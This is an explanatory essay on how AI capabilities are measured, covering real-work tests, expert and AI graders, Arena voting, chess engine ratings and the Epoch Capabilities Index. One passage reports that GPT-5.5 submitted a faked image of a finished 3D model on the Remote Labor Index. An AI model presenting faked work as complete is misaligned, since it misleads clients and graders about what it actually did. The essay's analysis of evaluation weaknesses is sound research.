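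Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the test in November with newer models. None of the six models met the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor when analyzing a data center. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2.

No model passed any task, partly because of how Epoch chooses them. Epoch had removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Models will keep failing a test if tasks are removed once AI can do them. The test is still useful for judging what is left to automate, but a count of the tasks AI has taken over should include the ones Epoch dropped.

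| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | Epoch AI's own work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Professionals, based on their jobs | Finished freelance projects | Epoch AI's regular work |
| Number of tasks | 1,320, of which experts graded 220 | 240 | 11 in October 2026 |
| What graders decide | Which work is better | Whether a client would accept it | Which requirements it meets |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% | 65% |
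| Latest best score | 74% (February 2026) | 16.1% (July 2026) | 82% (November 2026) |

### Equal on the index, 17 points apart at work

Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from dozens of benchmarks. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 scored 174, a record at the time. The two models' different results on Epoch's work show that models with similar index scores can differ considerably in how useful they are to a particular employer.

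A single number hides strengths and weaknesses that cancel out. The predecessors of GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 were two points apart on the index, but Lee found that Astra scored a record 170 on the mathematics version and 164 on the software engineering version, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. An employer who needs a programmer would prefer Fable 5.1, despite its lower overall score.

The benchmarks behind an index may also miss the same skills. Hong and colleagues note that benchmarks often consist of tasks that are easy to grade, and that AI companies sometimes train for them. On Epoch's own tasks, models did better at coding and data analysis than at work requiring judgment. If few of the benchmarks test judgment, the index can't measure it well.

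The 17-point gap doesn't show that Fable 5.2 is better at real work in general. The previous versions of the two models tied in October. If the gap had a standard deviation of 25 points across the 11 tasks, the standard error of the average gap would be about 7.5 points (25 ÷ √11). A 17-point gap would then be hard to explain by chance, but a 10-point gap wouldn't.

Another test from the same month gave the opposite order. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and biology, but found it weak at software engineering. They criticize GDPval for choosing occupations by their share of the economy, and instead chose the fields where they expect advanced AI to matter most. Because "real work" covers so many kinds of tasks, the selection can decide which model comes first.

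The index also doesn't specify what score a model needs before an employer would accept its work. Fable 5.2 could score highest on every benchmark and still write reports that someone has to correct. Only a comparison with an outside standard, such as Epoch's, can show whether its work is good enough.

### Code that passes the tests

Expert review and automatic grading can be compared directly on software tasks, because a program can run the code and an expert can read it. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), AI agents worked on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. METR ran automatic tests on the agents' code, then had reviewers judge whether the project could accept one attempt per task without substantial further work.

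According to METR, the reviewers looked for missing or incorrect core functions, too few tests for the new code, poor documentation, formatting errors and other quality problems. The agents often wrote code that worked but was hard to use without changes. Automatic tests usually check only whether the code works.

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found a similar problem with SWE-bench, a popular benchmark that asks models to fix real issues in open-source software. Project maintainers would not have accepted much of the AI code that passed its tests. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) reports that the maintainers objected to the code's style, its departures from project standards and its handling of complex logic.

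METR points out that the comparison with people was unequal, because human programmers normally get comments on their code and revise it, while the models had one attempt. Better instructions might also fix many of the faults. GDPval gives some support for this. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its files carefully before submitting them, its win rate rose by 5 points, and the black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs disappeared.

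These results matter for time horizons because METR's tasks also rely on automatic grading. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, discussing *METR Research Update*, thought the implications for them could be large but warned against taking the exact numbers from 18 tasks too seriously. The AI in the earlier example had a 4-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6. If reviewers rejected a quarter of its passing solutions at every task length, it would need to pass the tests 67% of the time to produce acceptable work 50% of the time. It reaches 67% on tasks of about 1 hour 48 minutes, so its horizon would fall by more than half. If the share of rejected solutions stayed the same from model to model, the doubling time would barely change. METR still considers benchmarks useful for comparing models, and recommends that forecasters treat them as one piece of evidence among several.

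### Errors that graders miss

Expert graders can see faults that automatic tests miss, but they can also be fooled. In one 3D modeling project from the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.5 submitted a faked picture of the finished model. A grader could discover this only by opening the 3D file and inspecting the shape. As AI work gets better, the remaining errors may take graders more time or skill to find. A win rate could then keep rising partly because graders miss more errors.

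Graders may also give too much weight to presentation. On GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1, which did particularly well on formatting and layout, had a higher win rate than GPT-5, which did particularly well on accuracy. This doesn't prove that the graders were superficial, because clients care about presentation too. But Brand and Burnham note that the public knows little about what either benchmark does to make graders think like a paying customer, although Mazeika and colleagues do instruct their graders to take the view of a reasonable client.

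Giving graders more time and having several of them check each piece of work should catch more errors, but more graders won't help if none of them has the necessary expertise. The Remote Labor Index avoids part of the problem by leaving out projects that are hard to judge in a web browser, such as building the server side of a website. That makes its grades more reliable but its projects less representative.

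### AI graders

AI graders would be much cheaper than experts. Patwardhan and colleagues built one from GPT-5, and it agreed with the human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. For a model level with the professionals, chance agreement is 50%, so the grader was 16 points above chance and the experts were 21 points above. Agreement was lower on the work of OpenAI's stronger models, which fits earlier evidence that models favor their own answers. Hong found a similar bias on Epoch's tasks, where models preferred their own work to better work by people.

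An AI that can't use professional design software can't properly check work made with it. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety calibrated AI graders on older models and then used them to grade newer ones. The AI graders overestimated GPT-5.5's pass rate by a factor of nearly 3 and Opus 4.8's by about 2.5. Opus 4.8 would have scored about 21% instead of 8.3%, which is higher than the score human graders gave Fable 5.

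The AI graders did put the models in roughly the right order, so they may be good enough for choosing between models, though not for estimating how much work AI can do. They are also more reliable when they have something definite to check. APEX-Agents, a benchmark of tasks in banking, consulting and law, has an AI check answers against a list of facts, an approach Brand and Burnham consider reasonable. OpenAI recommends using human experts to grade GDPval and excludes 12 of the 220 tasks from automatic grading because its AI grader can't grade them reliably.

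### Leaked and outdated tasks

An AI may do well because it has seen the answer. OpenAI published the instructions and files for GDPval's 220 graded tasks, which means companies could train on them. The Remote Labor Index keeps 230 of its 240 projects private, although this means outsiders can examine only the other ten. It also blocks websites that carry the finished work. Copies may survive elsewhere online, but Brand and Burnham expect the overall effect to be small.

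GDPval also gets easier with time. More than half of its tasks involve research, and the AI can search the web. About 5% of the tasks assume a date that has now passed. One task is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model tested in 2026 can look up what happened, which the professional who wrote the human version may not have been able to do. Other tasks may become harder or impossible as websites disappear, though Brand and Burnham found only two affected so far. Updating the tasks would solve both problems, but would require new human work and make scores from different years harder to compare.

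### What a round of grading costs

Patwardhan and colleagues put the cost of one expert review at $86, based on typical US wages. For each of the 220 tasks, they collected three attempts per model and had three experts grade each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. At $86 each, these would cost about $170,000 and take 3,600 hours. The real cost was probably lower, because the review time comes from experts seeing a task for the first time and later reviews should be faster, but experts this experienced usually earn more than the typical wage.

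At $361 per task, the human work for all 220 tasks is worth about $79,000. OpenAI needs this work only once, but has to pay for grading every time it tests a new model. Reusing the human work therefore removes the smaller cost. Grading one comparison per task would cost about $19,000 per model and give a margin of error of roughly 7 points. That margin is small enough to distinguish GPT-5.2 Pro from the models tested at GDPval's launch, but not from GPT-5.2.

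## Chess engines and chatbots rated against each other

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both need finished human work to compare with the AI's. Evaluators can instead compare AIs with each other and convert the results into ratings. Chess programmers have rated their programs this way since the 1980s and came to depend on it once people stopped being useful opponents.

### The last matches against people

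In 1997 Deep Blue, a special-purpose machine built by IBM, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3½ to 2½. Programs running on ordinary computers then drew three important matches, one against Vladimir Kramnik in 2002 and two against Kasparov in 2003. In 2005 Hydra, a machine with 64 processors, beat Michael Adams, then seventh in the world, by 5½ to ½. Later that year Ruslan Ponomariov became the last human known to beat a top program under normal tournament conditions. In 2006 Kramnik lost the last major match between a human and a program, 4–2, to Deep Fritz.

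Matches between people and computers gave only a rough idea of how strong the programs were. Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, counts only a few hundred notable games under standard tournament conditions in 40 years, with at most a dozen for any one version of a program. The US Chess Federation treats a rating from 25 or fewer games as provisional.

Developers therefore looked for substitutes, some of which resemble today's AI evaluations. In the late 1970s, Ivan Bratko and Daniel Kopec wrote a test of 24 chess positions that both people and programs could take. People's scores ranged from 2 to 21 and rose with their ratings. Ken Thompson had his machine Belle play against copies of itself that looked fewer moves ahead, and found that looking one move further ahead, counting each side's move separately, was worth about 200 rating points. In a later experiment, the gains were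 smaller beyond a depth of seven. During this period, one group of developers concluded that deeper search alone would not produce world-championship chess in the foreseeable future, while another projected a rating of 3400, far above any person's. Regan places Deep Blue's eventual strength between these two forecasts.

### What a rating gap means

Chess players use the Elo system, which converts the gap between two ratings into an expected score. A win counts as one point and a draw as half:

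expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap ÷ 400))

The curve is the one from item response theory, with an opponent in place of a test question.

| Rating gap | Odds | Stronger side's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 316 to 1 | 99.7% |

At a rating gap of 1,000 points, the weaker side's expected score is about 0.3% of the maximum. If it never wins, that is one draw in about 160 games.

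When the gap in strength is this large, games against people reveal almost nothing about an engine's strength. Suppose two chess engines are 1,000 and 1,100 rating points stronger than a grandmaster. The grandmaster would draw about one game in 160 against the weaker engine and one in 280 against the stronger. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power, the grandmaster would have to play each engine about 10,000 times to tell them apart. If the engines played each other, about 100 games would be enough.

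### Rating lists without people

Engine rating lists use the results of games between engines. The oldest well-known list, the Swedish SSDF, began in the 1980s, and Chessprogramming wiki's *Engine Rating Lists* dates two others, CCRL and CEGT, to 2005. These lists can use far more games than matches against people ever provided. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023), for example, rated the engine Wasp 6.5 at 3433 after its first 242 games.

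The Elo formula uses only the gap between ratings, so adding 500 points to every engine's rating would not change any prediction. A list therefore needs an anchor to set its overall level. The SSDF initially adjusted its list to match human ratings, lowering it by 49 points at one stage in 1985. According to a contributor to the TalkChess forum discussion *Real engine ELO*, the SSDF later lowered the whole list by 100 points, perhaps twice in 20 years, because engine ratings tend to inflate.

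Shifting every rating by the same amount doesn't help if engine points also differ in size from human ones. A rule of thumb from another TalkChess discussion, *a direct comparison of FIDE and CCRL rating systems*, estimates a player's World Chess Federation (FIDE) rating as 0.70 times the CCRL rating plus 840, so a gap of 100 points between engines would correspond to 70 points between people. Computer Chess Index (2026) connects its engine list to human play by running engines on the website Lichess, and its provisional formula makes 100 engine points worth about 55 Lichess points. Both conversions are rough, and there are hardly any informative human games to check them at the top. Ratings also differ between engine lists. A participant in *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?* estimated that engines at the level of strong amateurs were rated 200 to 250 points higher by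 CCRL than by CEGT, and attributed the difference to the software that fits the ratings.

Another way to compare engines with people is to rate their moves instead of their results. Regan compares each move with a strong engine's analysis, using thousands of human games to learn how accurately players of each rating choose their moves. By this method, Deep Blue played the 1997 match at a level of 2850, give or take 190 points, and Kasparov at 2585, give or take 260. Kasparov's best official rating was 2851, so he seems to have played well below his usual strength, although the margins of error are wide. The method measures similarity to the judging engine, Rybka 3, and Regan thinks it probably stops distinguishing players well before 3100.

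An engine's rating therefore shows its rank and its odds against other engines on the same list, but it doesn't reliably measure how much stronger the engine is than human players. A claim that an engine is "800 points above the world champion" is mostly an extrapolation.

Even the odds depend on the starting positions. Lewis explains that top engines make so few serious mistakes that they would draw endlessly from the normal start. Tournament organizers therefore use positions that give one side a moderate advantage, to see which engine is better at exploiting it or defending against it. Suppose the better of two engines wins 2 games out of 100 from the normal start and draws the rest. It scores 51%, which is a rating gap of 7 points. The engines then play both sides of 50 unbalanced positions. The better engine wins 30 games with the advantage, its opponent wins 15, and the other 55 are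 draws. The better engine now scores 57.5%, a rating gap of more than 50 points, though neither engine has changed. Lewis asks whether such tournaments measure a further part of chess ability or a slightly different game.

Draws could also make engine ratings saturate, much as benchmark scores do. Regan argues that if a strong engine could sometimes draw against any opponent, no opponent's rating could exceed its own by more than a fixed amount. An engine that drew 10% of its games against perfect play and lost the rest would score 5%, which corresponds to a gap of about 510 points.

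### Better by how much?

Elo ratings come from the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each player a strength. The odds that one player beats another are the ratio of their strengths. Doubling a player's strength doubles their odds of beating each opponent, which adds about 120 Elo points, and a player with zero strength would always lose. Lewis points out that this makes strength a ratio scale.

These ratings measure the odds of winning, however. This hardly matters in chess, because being good at a game is nearly the same as being likely to win it. In coding and science, people care about whether the program works or the discovery is real, and beating a rival is only indirect evidence of that. Lewis gives the example of a model that beats another 99.9% of the time on Codeforces, a site for programming contests. Its odds of winning are about 1,000 to 1, but it isn't 1,000 times better at coding.

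The size of the gap also depends on how small a difference the judge can detect, even when the actual difference stays the same. In another of Lewis's examples, Alice is 10% more productive than Bob. An employer who can reliably detect differences of 1% would nearly always hire Alice, so she would have a much higher "hiring Elo". If the employer could detect only differences of 50%, the choice would be almost random and their ratings would be close.

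Lewis has some doubts about chess too, because an engine could win every game against people without being endlessly better at chess. Engines beat grandmasters partly by finding moves no person would, but mainly because a player at that level loses only by making a clear mistake, and engines never make one.

### Chatbots ranked by votes

The best-known ranking of chatbots, Arena, applies the same statistical model to users' votes. On its website, launched in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a user writes a prompt and gets answers from two anonymous chatbots. The user can vote for either answer, call a tie, or say that both are bad, and sees the chatbots' names only after voting. Arena fits Bradley-Terry strengths to the votes and converts them to Elo-style points. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) notes that Arena gives old and new votes equal weight because it assumes that chatbots don't change, whereas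 Elo gives recent results more weight.

This is a cheap way to get human judgments, since the users write the prompts and vote for free. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported that Claude Fable 5 led in early September 2026 with 1507 points, give or take 5, from 27,189 votes. Eleven weeks later, IT之家 reported that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527. Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh with 1503, and the models in seventh to tenth place were within two points of each other.

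The small gaps mean that users choose the higher-rated model only slightly more than half the time. With a lead of 24 points, Gemini 4 Carbon should win about 53% of votes against Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 had the same rating as Claude Opus 4.6, which METR had tested in February, even though Fable 5.2 had just set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Perhaps most users' prompts are easy enough for both models to answer well, in which case the voters are like the employer who can't tell Alice from Bob. Users may also care more about tone or layout than the abilities that benchmarks test.

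The scores also don't always give the right odds. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, studied 1.8 million Arena votes and found that results between related models are more lopsided than their scores imply. Based on how both models did against the same other models, Llama 3 70B should have won 60.3% of decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, but it won 64.7%. One explanation is that similar models differ in only a few details, so voters can more easily see which is better. The order of the ranking barely changed when Bakshi and colleagues corrected for this, but the error matters to a company deciding whether its new version beats the old one, because it needs accurate odds between related models.

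Votes also don't show how satisfied people are. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tracked votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that never changed. The share of votes for "both are bad" averaged 17.1%, and for the same pair it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose even among votes from the same network address, so new users can't fully explain the rise. The stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend in 2024, when most of the votes were cast.

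Chen and colleagues estimate that a typical Arena model from August 2024 would score 78% against one from May 2023, equivalent to about 220 points. Yet "both are bad" made up 19.4% of all votes at the start of the period and 20.6% at the end, because users' standards had risen along with the models. Votes on unchanged models can correct for this drift. When Chen and colleagues used pairs of other models to estimate each month's change in standards, the average monthly rise fell from 1.40 points to 0.19. Keeping old models available would therefore give a voting site a fixed point from which to measure change, as human games once did for the engine lists.

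### Private tests and unequal data

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that Arena's ranking favored a few large companies. It drew on 2 million votes and found that some companies could privately test many unreleased variants of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. The paper discloses that several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which develops competing models.

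Picking the highest of several noisy scores inflates the result even when the variants are identical. To test this, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice without telling Arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena, the company that runs Arena, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error, about 20 points each way, overlapped. The margins do overlap, so the difference could easily be luck, but a developer allowed to keep the higher score benefits from that luck.

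The size of the advantage is less certain. Singh and colleagues put the gain in their simulation at about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena replied that the figure depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants' scores vary, and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. A simple calculation gives a similar result. A score from 3,000 votes between evenly matched models has a standard error of about 6 points, and the highest of 50 such scores is on average 2.25 standard errors too high, or about 14 points. A gain of this size is small relative to the whole ranking, but enough to move a model up several places near the top.

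Real differences between variants could add more. Two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097. LMArena considers it a good thing if testing helps companies find their best model, but the version voters like best may not be the best at anything else. Meta's Llama 4 entry was an experimental version customized for human preference. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer, in a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025).

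LMArena also pointed out that it published scores only for models that companies released. Willison thought this missed the main problem, because a company could see the private scores before choosing which model to release.

The dispute about data is harder to settle. Companies receive the prompts that users send to their models and can train on them. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed prompts graded by an AI, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain with real voters. The experiment still makes an advantage from Arena data plausible, particularly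 since the same training brought little benefit on other tasks.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. Its policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires at least 1,000 votes before a score appears. If a company tested the model before release, the score stays preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Arena also publishes a list of retired models, after Singh and colleagues found that it had silently withdrawn 205. But companies can still test several variants, withdraw them, and get the results privately. Singh and colleagues had wanted Arena to limit companies to perhaps three variants at a time and publish every score. Requiring new votes should remove most of the benefit of luck, but not the benefit of choosing or training a model to suit Arena's voters. According to *Leaderboard Hacking*, even an impartially run ranking can be manipulated if it relies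 on the Bradley-Terry model.

### Looking for contradictions

Ratings require a way to decide each contest, such as checkmate or a user's vote, but for some questions nobody can yet say which answer is better. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) propose asking an AI related questions and looking for answers that can't all be right. Evaluators only have to know how the answers should relate to each other, so they don't need an answer key or a human expert.

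Fluri and colleagues found that a chess engine could give opposite evaluations of boards that were equivalent under the rules. The gap between two such evaluations also shows how large the error must be at minimum. If an engine gives White a 70% chance of winning in one position and 40% in its equivalent, at least one estimate must be wrong by 15 percentage points or more, whatever the true chance is.

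The method can check forecasts without waiting for the outcome. GPT-4 predicted that some sports records would get better and then worse, although a record can only stand or improve. Probability forecasts can be checked in a similar way. If a model gives a law a 60% chance of passing by June and a 50% chance of passing by December, at least one forecast must be wrong, because a law that passes by June has also passed by December. Someone betting at those odds could guarantee a profit of at least 10 cents for every dollar at stake, and evaluators could use that profit to measure how serious the contradiction is.

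Fluri and colleagues also tested an AI on bail decisions and found a case in which it granted bail only after they added a felony to the defendant's record. That looks like a clear mistake, but the rule that an added felony shouldn't help a defendant get bail comes from legal and moral judgment, not logic. In areas like this, people have to agree on which answers contradict each other before they can count inconsistencies.

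Consistency checks can prove that an AI made a mistake, but they can't establish how capable it is. A model that gave every yes-or-no question a 50% chance would always give consistent probabilities for a question and its opposite, but its forecasts would be useless. Conversely, the chess results show that an engine can evaluate equivalent boards differently and still beat every human player.

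## The Epoch Capabilities Index: many benchmarks on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rates AI models using benchmark scores that mostly exist already. Its ratings are similar to those that chess engines and chatbots get from competing with each other, but it needs no matches or votes. It can place two models on the same scale even if they have never been evaluated on the same benchmark.

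*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the index's method. Epoch AI wrote the paper with two researchers from Google DeepMind, which also paid for it. But according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index is Epoch's own product and now combines 41 benchmarks.

The method combines benchmarks because individual ones saturate. A single benchmark may separate the leading models for only a few months, but linking easy benchmarks to hard ones lets researchers track progress for much longer.

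### The equation and the data

The index uses one equation for every score:

score = σ(α(C − D))

The score is the model's result on the benchmark, from 0 to 1. C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, measured in the same unit. σ is the logistic curve, 1 / (1 + e^−x), so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. α is the benchmark's slope, or discrimination.

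Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4 on today's scale, but their slopes differ.

| Model's capability | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model has to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 to do the same on ARC-AGI. So ARC-AGI is better at separating models close to its difficulty, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range.

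The equation is standard in item response theory, except that it uses a whole benchmark in place of a single question. Ho and colleagues used average scores because many benchmarks don't publish results for each question. This let them include far more benchmarks, but it makes the weighting somewhat arbitrary. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would make it count twice, even though the models' answers would be the same.

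The 2025 paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Testing every model on every benchmark would have produced 6,802 scores, so about four-fifths of the possible scores were missing. Ho and colleagues left out models with three scores or fewer, because such models do little to connect the benchmarks.

The software starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. Over a few seconds, it adjusts them to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values.

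Many sets of values would fit equally well. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty leaves the gaps between them unchanged. Doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving the slopes also makes no difference. Ho and colleagues removed this ambiguity by giving WinoGrande, a common-sense test from 2019, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65.

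Epoch later stretched and shifted the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Those models were 0.84 units apart in the paper, so one of the paper's units equals about 24 points on the published index. The leading models were improving by 0.55 units a year, or about 13 points.

### Comparing models that share no test

Suppose every slope is 1. The gap between a model's capability and a test's difficulty is then the natural logarithm of the model's odds of success, ln(score ÷ (1 − score)). Model X took only WinoGrande and scored 88%. Model Y took only a harder test, B, and scored 50%. Model Z took both and scored 95% on WinoGrande and 27% on B.

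| What we want to know | Working | Result |
|---|---|---|
| X's capability | 0 + ln(0.88 ÷ 0.12) | 1.99 |
| Z's capability | 0 + ln(0.95 ÷ 0.05) | 2.94 |
| B's difficulty | 2.94 − ln(0.27 ÷ 0.73) | 3.94 |
| Y's capability | 3.94 + ln(0.50 ÷ 0.50) | 3.94 |

Y comes out 1.95 units above X, but they share no test, so the whole comparison depends on Z. If Z had scored 97% on WinoGrande instead of 95%, its capability would be 3.48, and B's difficulty and Y's capability would both rise by 0.53. For Y, that increase equals about a year of frontier progress.

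The real index is less fragile because many models connect each pair of benchmarks. A score near a benchmark's ceiling also has little influence on the capability estimate for a model that has other scores, since even large changes in capability barely change the predicted score near the ceiling. The problem remains where few models connect the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which nearly all models still score close to zero.

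An early data set from Epoch AI shows the same kind of chain with real models. GSM8K contains grade-school math word problems, and OTIS Mock AIME contains competition math problems. Dashes mark scores missing from that data set.

| Model | Index | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 117 | 70% | – | – |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126 | 92% | 1% | – |
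| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130 | – | 7% | 1% |
| GPT-5 (medium reasoning) | 150 | – | 87% | 25% |

Llama 2 70B and GPT-5 have no test in common in this table. GPT-4 links them because it has scores on both the word problems and the competition problems, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 also have scores on the latter. The table also helps show what the index numbers mean in practice. A model at 126 could do school mathematics but almost no competition problems, and a model at 150 could do most competition problems and a quarter of the problems in FrontierMath's easier tiers.

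### How precise the scores are

Epoch has since replaced the paper's fitting method with a Bayesian one, which produces a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) says this gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and lets models be compared directly. The published score is the average of the plausible values, and its 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

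Epoch now fixes the scale with two models instead of the WinoGrande benchmark, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at exactly 130 and GPT-5 at exactly 150. Those two models therefore have no interval, and any other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

The new method also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. Under Epoch's formula, scores near 0% or 100% locate a model less precisely than scores in the middle, because the curve flattens faster than the noise shrinks. For example, suppose that scores on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope typically miss the prediction by 10 percentage points in the middle of the range. The standard error in a model's position would then be about 2 index points for a score of 50%, more than 4 for a score of 95%, and nearly 10 for a score of 99%. Epoch therefore includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, after adjusting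 for things like lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests.

Small leads on the index therefore need support from several tests. In Lee's comparison, GPT-6 Astra led GPT-5.6 Sol by four points and Claude Fable 5.1 by two, which is less than two months of progress at 13 points a year. A dozen benchmarks like the one above, all with scores near 50%, would reduce the error for one model to about 0.6 points, but only if the errors were independent. They probably aren't, because models from the same company often score higher than predicted on the same kinds of test.

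Scores are also much more precise for some models than for others. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) built its own capability scale for 782 models to track AI prices. The median standard error was 0.135 units, but individual errors ranged from 0.033 to 3.337. A ranking that gives every score to the same number of digits doesn't show these differences in precision.

The choice of settings is another source of error. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, notes that the ECI uses each model's best score on a benchmark across settings such as the amount of reasoning. In Epoch's early data, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 40% on OTIS Mock AIME without extended reasoning and 69% with it. Taking the best score makes sense for measuring what a model can do, but it favors models that people have tested in many ways, much as private testing did on Arena.

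### Evidence for a single scale

The equation gives each model only one capability number. This could fail badly if abilities in mathematics, programming and common sense were largely unrelated, but in practice, models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the rest.

Epoch AI measured how similarly benchmarks rank models using rank correlations, which are 1 when two benchmarks put models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median correlation between benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. The index had a median correlation of 0.90 with its own benchmarks, but this is weaker evidence because the index is calculated from their scores.

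Part of the agreement between benchmarks comes from comparing old models with new ones. Among schoolchildren aged 5 to 18, taller children usually have larger vocabularies, because both increase with age. Similarly, almost any test will rank GPT-2, from 2019, below a model from 2025. Epoch warns that benchmarks covering a long period tend to show higher correlations. A correlation among models released within the same few months would be better evidence of a common ability, though it would be based on fewer models.

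Indexes that use other data give similar rankings:

- *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) built a capability measure from a different set of benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.95 with the ECI over 118 model versions. When it used the ECI instead of its own measure, its estimate of how fast models lose value changed by about 3%.
- *Messier* (2026) fitted a simpler model, with no slopes, to the results of AI agents on individual tasks. Its ranking of 74 models had a correlation of 0.84 with the ECI.

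These results make it unlikely that the broad ranking depends on Epoch's choice of benchmarks, although they have the same problem with old and new models.

Ho and colleagues also tested the index against METR's time horizons. They used about 60% of the models that had both measures to fit a line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon, then checked the line on the rest. It accounted for 85% of the variation in the log horizons (an R² of 0.85). Only 18 individual benchmarks had enough data for the same test, and their median R² was 0.62. Predictions from SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, were less accurate than guessing the average, even though METR's tasks are mostly software tasks. A few benchmarks had a higher R² than the index, including FrontierMath with 0.97, but on only about ten models.

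The fitted relationship was:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

For GPT-5, with a capability of 2.65, this gives a horizon of about 181 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 137. Each doubling of the horizon corresponds to 0.19 units of capability, or about 4.5 points on the published index. This is close to the rule of thumb Epoch AI gave when it launched the index, that 5 points were worth roughly one doubling.

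A later model, GPT-6 Astra, provides a rough check. Its score of 166 is 16 points above GPT-5's, which should mean 3.2 doublings, or a horizon about nine times as long. That would be 21 hours from METR's original estimate for GPT-5, or 32 hours from its revised one. METR's November 2026 update put GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about one working week. The rule was off by less than one doubling over more than a year, which is good for something so simple. But it only predicts performance on tasks like METR's, and Naam's figures suggest that horizons on companies' own work are far shorter.

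### "Claudiness" and other exceptions

One number can't describe everything about a model. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for further patterns using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that account for the most variation. The largest component accounted for about half of the variation. Its main weights were all positive and similar in size, so it looks like general capability.

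The next component gave high weights to tests in which AI agents do office work or operate a computer, and negative weights to tests of vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch called it "Claudiness" because five Claude models scored highest on it; GPT-5 scored lowest. The component was barely larger than those found in random data of the same shape, so on its own it could be a coincidence, but it fits Anthropic's well-known emphasis on programming and agents.

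Ho and colleagues found similar exceptions when they compared the index's predictions with actual scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a photograph was taken, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better.

Epoch's versions of the index for mathematics and software engineering use the same scale as the general one. If a model has a general score of 155 and a mathematics score of 160, its mathematics results are what we would expect from a model with a general score of 160. According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), Claude's advantage in software has lasted through most generations. The gap in mathematics may be closing, since the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7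 were within a point of their general scores.

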